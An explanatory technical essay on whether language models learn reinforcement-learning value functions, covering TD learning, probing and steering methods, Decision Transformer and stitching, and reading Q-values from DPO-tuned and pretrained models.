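# Do language models learn value functions for decisions with delayed rewards?

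## What a value function is and what would show that a model has one

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation onwards. Agents need these estimates most when rewards come late. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets no reward at move twelve, but it can still compare moves by estimating how likely each one is to lead to a win.

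Language models, the networks behind chatbots, get their basic training by predicting text, and their designers do not usually build in a value function. But people now use them as agents on tasks where an early step decides a much later outcome. Some researchers think that something like a value function forms inside these models as a by-product of training. Others think that the training rules one out. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for different things.

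### States, returns and values

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent finds itself in a state, s, and takes an action, a. The environment responds with a number, the reward r, and a new state, s′. The loop then repeats, in many tasks until an episode (one game, say, or one trip through a maze) comes to an end. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Its return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

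G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount, γ, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight.

The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

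A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto describe a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves at random, with a discount of 0.9 and a penalty for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot where it will probably hit the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent somewhere better. Both values would change if the agent followed a different policy, so anyone who looks for "the value of this position" inside a language model has to decide whether to look for its value under perfect play or under the model's own, possibly poor, play.

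Values in neighbouring states constrain each other. If p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s produces reward r and next state s′, then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γV(s′))

where the second sum runs over all next states and rewards. This is the Bellman equation. A state is worth the reward expected on the way out of it plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands. For the best possible policy, the corresponding equation for action values replaces the average over the next actions with the maximum:

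Q(s,a) = expected r + γ × expected maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Kevin Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it is unclear how to get a policy from V alone. V gives only the value of each state, so to choose an action the agent must also know which state each action leads to. With Q, which gives the value of each action in a state, the agent can take the action with the highest value.

For example, an agent in a state called Start can choose Left or Right. Left gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state called B, where the only available action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, Q(Start, Left) is 2 and Q(Start, Right) is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that considers only the next reward goes Left and gets the lower discounted return. For an agent that chooses Left or Right with equal probability, V(Start) is 5.5, so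 Right has an advantage of 3.5 and Left has an advantage of −3.5.

### Learning the values, or computing them

An agent that does not know the payoffs in advance can learn them by temporal difference (TD) learning. After each step it adjusts its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment. The TD error, in the outer brackets, is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the earlier estimate. The update is a form of bootstrapping because it corrects one estimate using another, without waiting for the final outcome. Q-learning applies the same rule to action values, using the highest Q available in the next state. In the 1988 paper that gave TD methods their general form, Sutton traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations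 of two successive positions to modify the earlier evaluation.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly goes Right. On the first trip, its estimate for Right stays at 0 because its estimate for B is still 0 when it arrives there. It then collects 10 and raises its estimate for B to 5. On the second trip, this raises its estimate for Right to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. If the agent already knows that Left is worth 2, it now rates Right higher. The agent could instead update only after each episode ends, moving its estimate for Right halfway towards the full return, which here is always 9.

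| Episode | TD estimate of B | TD estimate of Q(Start, Right) | Estimate of Q(Start, Right) from full returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 7.875 |

The full-return learner is ahead throughout, but this problem favors it because nothing is random and the payoff is one step away. Sutton argued in 1988 that TD methods generally converge faster and predict better. TD has the advantage when outcomes are noisy and many routes pass through B. Every visit to B then improves the same estimate, and an agent that finds a new route to B can use that estimate to value the route immediately.

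Both learners are model-free, meaning they choose by stored action values. A model-based agent instead has a map of where each action leads and computes the values from it. If it is told that Right leads to B and that B gives a reward of 10, it can compute a value of 9 for Right without making a trip.

The two agents respond differently when a payoff changes. Suppose B's payoff drops from 10 to 1 after the third episode. The model-based agent sees the new payoff once, computes 0.9 for Right, and goes Left from then on. The TD learner's estimate for Right rises from 4.5 to about 6.2 on its first trip after the drop, because its estimate for B was still 8.75 when it arrived. It makes six trips to B after the drop before its estimate for Right falls below 2.

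### What the training of a language model requires

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it reads a vast amount of human writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In the vocabulary above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the output probabilities are the policy. Pretraining uses no reward, and the score at each position measures the prediction of a single token.

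Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning. The model produces a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a checking program or a second model trained on human preferences assigns it a reward, often only once, at the end. A policy gradient method then changes the weights in proportion to

G × ∇ log π(a|s)

which makes each token in the rollout more probable to the degree that the return was high. Murphy's table of methods lists REINFORCE, the simplest of this family, as learning a policy and nothing else. In the Start problem, trips to the Right earn 9 and trips to the Left earn 2, so the updates on average favour Right. The agent ends up going there reliably although no part of it holds the number 9. Good choices about delayed rewards are therefore no proof of a value function.

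Other methods add a critic, a network or output head that estimates values while the policy is being trained. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended this use of value functions in a November 2025 interview. Even then, the critic may represent values that the policy does not.

Sutton's doubts begin earlier, with pretraining. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning defines the right thing to do as whatever brings reward. He said imitating text has no such definition: "There's no right thing to say," because there is no goal. This matters to him because a value function predicts an outcome, and without a goal there is no outcome to predict. In his example, a chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that immediately reinforces the capture. The founder of a company that may take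 ten years to pay off learns from signs of progress in the same way. Patel objected that the models do have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them, though he allowed that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

Patel replied at more length the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which "the episode is a token long" and the model earns reward for predicting the true token. But the return in a one-step episode is just the next reward, so a value function for such episodes would not estimate delayed rewards. His stronger argument is that training a model to predict text favors representations of the world the text describes, and that developers then apply reinforcement learning to a network that already has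 those representations.

Chess records show how learning to predict text could produce values. A record usually gives the moves and then the result, so predicting the result means estimating who won from the moves. If a win counts as a reward of 1, the probability of winning from a position is V for that position, under the policy of the people who played. But the pressure to estimate V is weak in the middle of the game, because the model has to predict the result only at the end. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) report TD-like signals in Meta's Llama 3 70B on tasks that include a variant of psychologists' two-step task. To explain these signals, they offer the related hypothesis that TD learning may help a network predict text by giving it a more general model of the task.

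Sutton's argument is about what counts as correct under the training objective. It does not settle what a network learns while being trained to meet that objective, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Four different claims

"The model has a value function" can mean that the model represents values. At Start, some pattern in its activations would then vary with the values of Left and Right, and an observer who knew the pattern could use it to tell that Right is worth more.

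Having a value function can also mean that the model uses those values to choose. In practice, a model can represent values without acting on them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language agents in a grid maze and a simulated web shop. They could often identify the better action from a model's activations when its policy preferred a worse one.

Bootstrapping is only one way a network could come to have accurate values. It could also have learned them from training data that contained them, or by averaging final outcomes. The sign of bootstrapping is the pattern in the table, where the value of Start does not change after the first visit to B, then rises gradually as B's value passes back.

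Look-ahead is also different from using stored action values. A network that plans represents B and the reward there while it is still at Start, and goes Right because of that, so it doesn't need a stored value for Right. A network with a perfect set of stored action values can choose correctly at Start and doesn't have to represent B until it gets there.

A model must represent values in some form to use or bootstrap them. Apart from that, evidence that a model does one of these things is weak evidence that it does the others, and much confusion comes from treating a result about representation as a result about planning.

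### Fitting behaviour

The oldest kind of test uses only choices. The experimenter writes down several candidate learners, calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each, and prefers the candidate with the highest probability. This requires a rule that turns values into choice probabilities. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choices are. With τ = 1 and Left known to be worth 2, the TD learner in the table would choose Right with probability 0.12 after one episode and the full-return learner would choose it with probability 0.92, so a modest number of choices could tell them apart.

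Quite different mechanisms can produce the same choices, and fitting candidate mechanisms to those choices only ranks the ones the researchers included. A language model that always goes Right may have stored values, planned the route, repeated a pattern in its prompt, or echoed the many stories in which people pass up a small reward for a larger one. Better experiments create situations where the candidate mechanisms predict different choices. For example, after the sudden drop in B's payoff, a planner and a model-free learner behave differently for several episodes.

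### Probing

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The simplest probe is linear, v = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at some layer and the researchers fit w and b so that v matches values they have computed separately. If the probe predicts value accurately for states outside its training data, the activations contain information about value.

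Even if a probe can predict value from a network's activations, the activations may not contain value itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that a good score may reflect the probe more than the network. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives the same warning about larger probes, which may "learn the task" themselves. This is a particular risk with value functions because value depends on the state. If the activations encode an agent's position in a maze, a flexible probe can work out the distance to the exit and so compute a value that the network never computed.

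Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They trained the same probe on randomised labels, which it could match only by memorising, then subtracted its score on those labels from its score on the real ones. They called the difference selectivity. A probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity. Another useful comparison is a network with random weights, since a probe can decode a surprising amount of information even from random features.

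None of these checks shows that the network relies on what the probe found. Belinkov and two co-authors built datasets in which a property did not help with a network's task, and probes could still learn to predict that property from the network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, also distinguishes information that is present in a model from information the model depends on.

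### Intervention

Researchers test whether a network uses a quantity by changing that quantity and watching what happens. They may set the relevant activations to zero, swap in activations from another situation, or steer the network by adding a chosen pattern to its activations.

A drop in performance is weak evidence by itself, because damage almost anywhere can make a network worse at almost anything. Demircan and colleagues therefore also disabled features from the same layers that had little correlation with TD errors, and compared the effects. A change in behaviour under steering can also mislead, because the steering may have acted through text the model wrote earlier. In the first experiment of *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a model wrote descriptions of two zones while being steered and later chose between them. The steering made some descriptions more positive,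 and that wording alone shifted the choice when the model reread them without steering. In the second experiment, the descriptions were written without steering, and the model was steered only while reading them. The steering still shifted the choice, and altered text could not have been the cause.

When steering fails to change behaviour, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the direction that best reads a quantity out of a network may not be the one through which the network uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an example in a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Steering along the probe's direction achieved at most three quarters of the intended effect, and steering along a fixed direction often pushed the quantity the wrong way. Control was reliable only when the method also accounted for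 how the model's output stage converts activations into movements. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction might have wrongly concluded that the model made little use of the quantity.

The most convincing interventions test for an effect that general damage to the model would not produce. In the Start problem, Right is worth 0.9 times the value of B, so an agent that uses its estimate of B's value should switch to Left when an experimenter lowers that estimate below about 2.22. It should still predict that Right leads to B.

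## Decision Transformer: choosing actions without a value function

The first case is a transformer designed to work without a value function. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the GPT architecture, a standard design for language models, on records of video games and simulated robots. This was offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed log of earlier attempts and cannot try anything new. The leading methods for this estimate action values, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether sequence prediction could replace those methods.

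### Asking for a return

Each logged attempt, or trajectory, becomes a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s and a are the states and actions. R is the return-to-go, the undiscounted return from that step onwards, which the researchers can calculate because they know how each attempt ended. The network learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go and state, together with the last few dozen steps.

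When the network acts, nobody knows the return yet, so the user supplies a desired return. The network outputs an action, the program subtracts any reward from the desired return, and the cycle repeats. In the Start problem, the log would contain trips Left with the label 2 and trips Right with the label 10. If the user asks for 10, the network outputs Right, because only trips Right have that label. The network doesn't need to compare the two returns, because the user already chose the higher one.

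Chen and colleagues argued that a Decision Transformer does not need bootstrapping. TD learning passes a late reward back one step at a time, and it can become unstable when a neural network stores the estimates. A Decision Transformer has the final outcome in its input at every training step, and its attention layers can link an early action directly to a late reward. It also does not need to discount future rewards, and discounting can make an agent short-sighted.

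The Decision Transformer paper mainly compares its method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the log. It also tests imitating only the best attempts in the log.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating the best attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 28.5 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 6.6 |
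| Pong (Atari) | 106.1 | 111.9 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hopping robot, all reward at the end | 78.5 | 2.0 | 70.6 |
| Key-to-Door, success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% | 95.1% |

A score of 100 matches a professional player on the Atari games and an expert policy on the robot tasks. Across nine robot datasets with ordinary rewards, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9.

The Key-to-Door task tests delayed reward most directly. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key in the first room. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer nearly always succeeded, while CQL rarely did.

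But imitating only the successful trajectories worked as well as Decision Transformer. Every success in the log includes picking up the key, so a network that copies the successes will pick it up too. Imitation did badly on Atari, where the log was small and the best tenth of it left little to learn from. But Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that it did well on robot tasks. They moved all the rewards in nine robot datasets to the final step, and a small non-transformer network that imitated the top 10% of trajectories averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. The transformer architecture may not matter much either. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small network called RvS, which takes only the current state and the requested return as input, matches Decision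 Transformer on most of the standard robot tasks.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the return as well as the action. In Key-to-Door, its estimated probability of success changed as events unfolded, and its attention concentrated on moments such as picking up the key. A transformer can therefore learn state values from final outcomes if it is trained to predict them. This experiment does not show whether the ordinary version, which predicts only actions, also represents them.

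### Luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a network of this kind would learn from unlimited data. If β(a|s) is how often the log contains action a in state s, the network's policy for a requested return R is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The policy takes each action's frequency in the log and raises it if the action makes the return R more likely. So the network learns something about delayed rewards, but it learns the probability of one particular return, whereas an action value averages over all possible returns.

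The difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the log contains both choices equally often. If the user asks for a return of 10, the formula gives the gamble a probability of 1, because the sure option never gives 10. A value learner would estimate an expected return of 5 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble, so it would choose the sure option.

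Asking for 5 would fix this, but the user would then be supplying the value, because they would have to know in advance that 5 is the best average return available. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that in practice users usually request more than the theoretical maximum. This pushes the network towards high-scoring behaviour but also takes it outside its training data.

Sometimes no requested return makes the agent reliably choose the best action. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action usually gives a return of 1 but is rare in the log, while a bad action is common but seldom gives that return. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time and makes up 10% of the log, while the bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of the log, so an agent asked for a return of 1 picks each action half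 the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, but would succeed in 90% if it always picked the good action. Asking for a return of 0 gives even worse results.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba tested the problem on real networks in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). In a small gambling game where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the others lose on average, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 and CQL earned the full 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, which also involves luck, Decision Transformer's best win rate was 57% and CQL's was 70%. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of a five-million-step log did not help the return-conditioned agent.

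They also proved that, with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably deliver what the user requests only if knowing the outcome of a logged attempt would not help predict what the environment does next. The return does not meet this condition in the gambling example, because a return of 10 shows that the gamble paid off.

Their fix, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the agent did, using a clustering method that penalises any information about luck, and then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the example above, the gamble would be labelled 0 and the sure option 5, so requesting a return of 5 would select the sure option. ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048. Its labels estimate expected return, so it effectively puts values back into the training data, though it computes them by averaging final outcomes, without bootstrapping.

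Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on the damage from luck. Suppose that an episode lasts H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the chance of an unexpected reward or next state is at most ε at each step. Suppose also that the requested return occurs in at least a fraction α of the logged attempts from each starting state, and that the request falls by each reward received. The average return then falls short of the request by at most

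ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in a hundred achieved the requested return (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway.

If nothing is random, the limit is 0, and an agent asked for the best possible return will achieve it, provided the log contains complete attempts that got that return. Such attempts can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with no randomness in which the number of logged attempts needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs about ten billion. A value learner can learn from far fewer, because the useful steps can be spread across different attempts.

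### Stitching

Researchers call this ability stitching. Suppose a log contains two trips. One goes from A to B to a dead end and earns nothing. The other goes from D to B to a goal worth 10. Neither trip goes from A to the goal, but together they contain every step of that route.

Q-learning finds the route by learning from the second trip that B can lead to a return of 10, then passing that value back to the move from A to B. A learner that averages the full returns of logged trips separately for each move would give the move from A to B a value of 0, because the only trip that started with it earned nothing. A Decision Transformer has a similar problem, because no sequence starting at A is labeled with a return of 10. Even if it reaches B, its input still includes A, and every logged trip that visited A went on to the dead end.

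Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a version of this test in which a point moves around a wall. Decision Transformer failed completely. RvS, which has no memory of earlier steps, did almost as well as the value learners. It copied the usual move from the starting area instead of working out the route, and that move took it to a place where the log showed the way to the goal. When the researchers added trips that left the starting area in another direction, RvS failed as well, and one of the two value-learning methods also struggled. If a stitching test has no such distracting trips, a method can therefore pass it by copying common moves.

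*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching as a kind of generalisation. It studies agents that receive a destination instead of a requested return. Such an agent trains on pairs of a state and a later state from the same trajectory. A stitching test uses pairs that never occur in the same trajectory, such as A and the goal. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the new data would also lack these pairs.

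A popular set of maze datasets was a poor test because most of the test pairs already occurred together in the training data. On new datasets without this flaw, Decision Transformer and RvS performed poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

Changing the training data did help. For a logged move from A towards B, the change involves finding another trajectory that passes near B and using a later point on it as a new goal. The move from A towards B then also becomes an example of how to reach that goal. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. It requires a measure of which states are close together, but no value function, so an agent may be able to stitch trajectories because they were already joined in its training data.

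### Adding learned values

Other researchers went back to Q-learning. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first trained CQL on the log and then used its estimates to correct the return labels. Working backwards from the end of each trajectory, they set

R(t−1) = r(t−1) + max(R(t), V(s(t)))

If CQL's value estimate for a state is higher than the return the trajectory went on to collect, the estimate replaces that return. In the example, CQL gives B a value of 10, so the move from A to B gets the label 10 instead of 0. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

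On the largest of four mazes, relabelling raised the score from 2.3 to 31.0, compared with 49.6 for CQL. Discounting the returns as well, to match CQL's discounted values, raised it to 62.0. Relabelling did not help on the simplest maze. It also did not help on robot tasks with all the reward at the end, where CQL learned little. On one of these robot datasets, it lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6 because CQL had overestimated the value of most states.

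Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the original labels and trained a separate critic by TD learning. Their transformer minimises

imitation error − α × Q(s, a)

where a is the action it proposes and α sets the weight of the critic's estimate. The transformer therefore learns to stay close to the logged actions while preferring those that the critic rates highly. When it acts, it proposes an action for each of several requested returns, and the program picks the one with the highest Q. Across three mazes this method averaged 172.5, against 33.9 for Q-learning Decision Transformer and 13.8 for the original.

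Hu and colleagues also tested the critic's two roles separately on a walking-robot task. The transformer scored 79.4 without a critic, 87.6 when the critic only picked among its proposed actions, 97.7 when the critic was used only in training, and 98.5 when it was used for both. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the critic was not used to choose actions, but the scores alone cannot show whether the transformer had learned to represent values itself.

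### Whether scale closes the gap

More data improves Decision Transformer on some tasks. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found that five times as much data multiplied its average Atari score by 2.5. But Atari games are nearly deterministic, so they are a weak test of how the method handles luck. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists stitching as a limitation of the method, and *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) again repairs it by adding learned Q-values.

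Scale seems to help more when the agent has a critic. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Some critics learned by TD and others from full returns. Both could stitch, though performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. TD had a slight advantage, but the critic's size mattered much more.

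The A and B example used a separate estimate for each move, but in a neural network, learning about one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The network can therefore sometimes combine experiences without bootstrapping. These agents estimated values and gathered their own data, so their success does not show that a larger Decision Transformer would stitch. It does mean that stitching by a large network is only weak evidence that the network learned by bootstrapping.

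## Reading action values off a language model's output probabilities

The critics that improved Decision Transformer had to be trained separately. Some researchers argue that a language model already has action values, because they can be calculated from its output probabilities using an identity from reinforcement learning. The algebra is correct, but it works for every language model, good or bad, so only further evidence can show that the resulting numbers predict future outcomes.

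### Text as a decision process

If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, each action adds a token to the text. The current state and action therefore determine the next state, and the process never returns to an earlier state. The episode ends when the model outputs a special end token, and researchers usually leave rewards undiscounted (γ = 1).

An ordinary optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q. A language model usually samples from several plausible tokens, so researchers compare it with an agent that also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) defines "soft" values for such an agent, which count future bonuses as well as future rewards. In text, Q(s,a) = r + V(s′) still holds, with the bonuses included in V.

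In each state the agent chooses π to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which equals

τ log Z − τ × KL(π, p), where p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/τ) over all actions. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by setting π equal to p. It then gets τ log Z, which is the soft value V(s). Taking the logarithm of p gives the soft-optimal identity:

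log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Suppose the text so far ends in "New", and a model gives "York" a probability of 0.7, "Zealand" 0.2 and "Jersey" 0.1. At τ = 1, the difference between two tokens' Qs is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because V cancels. The Q of "York" is therefore higher than that of "Zealand" by log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 and higher than that of "Jersey" by log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. The probabilities don't determine V, so the Q of "York" could be −0.36 (if V is 0) or 9.64 (if V is 10). The differences between Qs are proportional to τ, so they would double at τ = 2.

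When developers tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this training. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between the two, and it adds a term to the identity:

log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

A token now has a high Q only if the model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. If the reference model strongly favoured "York", the order of the values changes:

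| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Q − V, entropy bonus | Q − V, reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Zealand | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.61 | 1.39 |
| Jersey | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.69 |

"York" is still the most probable token but now has the lowest Q. Some papers include the extra term, τ log π_ref(a|s), in Q. The first identity then keeps its form, but part of each token's "value" comes only from its probability under the reference model.

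*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives a formula for Q in this setting when the only reward, R, comes at the end. Q is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/τ) over many completions that the reference model generates from just after the token. Suppose half of these completions are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The ordinary expected return is 0.5, but the soft Q is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.05. At a low τ, the soft Q is closer to the reward of the best completion than to the average reward.

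### A preference-tuned model as a Q-function

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this reasoning to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people have marked the one they prefer. DPO trains the language model on these pairs directly, without a separate reward model to score its responses. It assumes that people prefer response w to response l with probability

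σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and it uses τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward R(y) of a whole response y. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, so there are no later states to value. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same training rule token by token. For each token,

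τ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The right-hand side has the form of an undiscounted TD error. In the sum over a whole response, every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the total reward minus V(prompt).

For example, a three-token response earns a reward of 4 at the end. V is 1 at the prompt, 3 after the first token and 2 after the second. The three terms are 2, −1 and 2, and they add up to 3, which is the reward of 4 minus the V(prompt) of 1. Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(prompt), so it cancels when DPO compares them. DPO can therefore learn from judgements of whole responses and still assign separate credit to each token.

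To test whether this credit made sense, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and added two errors. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The DPO model's log ratios changed mainly at the altered words. Two other posts gave similar results. The second error still stood out in the log ratios after the first, which Rafailov and colleagues considered a promising sign of stitching. But each error already contradicts the post when it appears, so a detector of false statements would produce the same pattern. A better test of delayed credit would use a token that looks harmless when it appears but leads to a bad result later.

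They also used the identity to predict that searching for probable text with a DPO model would work as well as searching with a separately trained value function, which some systems use to rate unfinished continuations. By the telescoping argument, the best continuation under the penalised reward and the optimal V is also the most probable one under the optimal policy.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. They used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. For 256 posts, GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one people had preferred. Keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, about as much as other researchers had gained with a trained value function. With more than five, the summaries became far longer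 and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpreted as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The gain fits their theory, but it would also occur if DPO had only made good summaries more probable.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later tested the log ratio as a score for complete responses. They trained two kinds of scorer from the same language models and preference pairs, one using the log ratio and the other a new linear output head. Across six models, the log ratio was generally less accurate than the linear head on paraphrased or translated test responses, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to maths or code. They also found that raising the log ratio of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning, whereas an estimate of a response's eventual success should depend less on its wording.

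Log ratios can also be accurate without leading to good choices. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log ratios identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never wrote a valid route itself. This can happen because the log ratio measures only how much a route's probability differs from its probability under the reference model. If training raises a valid route's probability from one in a trillion to twenty in a trillion, its log ratio is 3.0, well above zero, but the model will still practically never write it.

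### Rewards recovered from pretrained models

DPO learns from human judgements, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extended the claim to any model trained to predict text. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. One such method finds the Q-function whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. If the recorded actions are the tokens of a text, this is the same objective as next-token prediction. A model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, are therefore a solution, and Li and colleagues treat them as Q.

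They then rearrange the Bellman equation to get a reward for each token:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

The logits supply both terms, because V is τ log Σ exp(Q/τ). Adding up the rewards for a whole response gives

R(response) = τ log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

For a given prompt, the response with the highest recovered reward is therefore the one that the model considers most probable.

Li and colleagues proved two theorems on the assumption that whoever wrote the training text was soft-optimal for some unknown true reward. According to the first, the recovered reward gives preference probabilities within τHε/2 of the true ones, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log probability. At τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.05 for a 10-token response but 0.5 for a 100-token one, which is too loose to be useful.

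The second theorem compares the pretrained model with a new policy that maximises the recovered reward. The pretrained model's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar text and more mistakes. The new policy's shortfall is at most proportional to Hε. Repeating the procedure doesn't improve the policy further, because the new policy is already optimal for its own recovered reward.

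The formula for R implies that this new policy, with no other term in the objective, always writes the pretrained model's most probable response. The theorem thus describes the benefit of making a model less random, and that benefit depends on the assumption that the writers were pursuing the true reward.

In the first experiment, the reward recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher for the better of two responses 70.2% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. But the recovered reward did much better on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) than on maths (56.7%) and code (53.2%), where guessing would score about 50%. Maths and code are the closest to a test of predicted success, because their answers are right or wrong. The model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions,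 so the high scores may not come entirely from pretraining.

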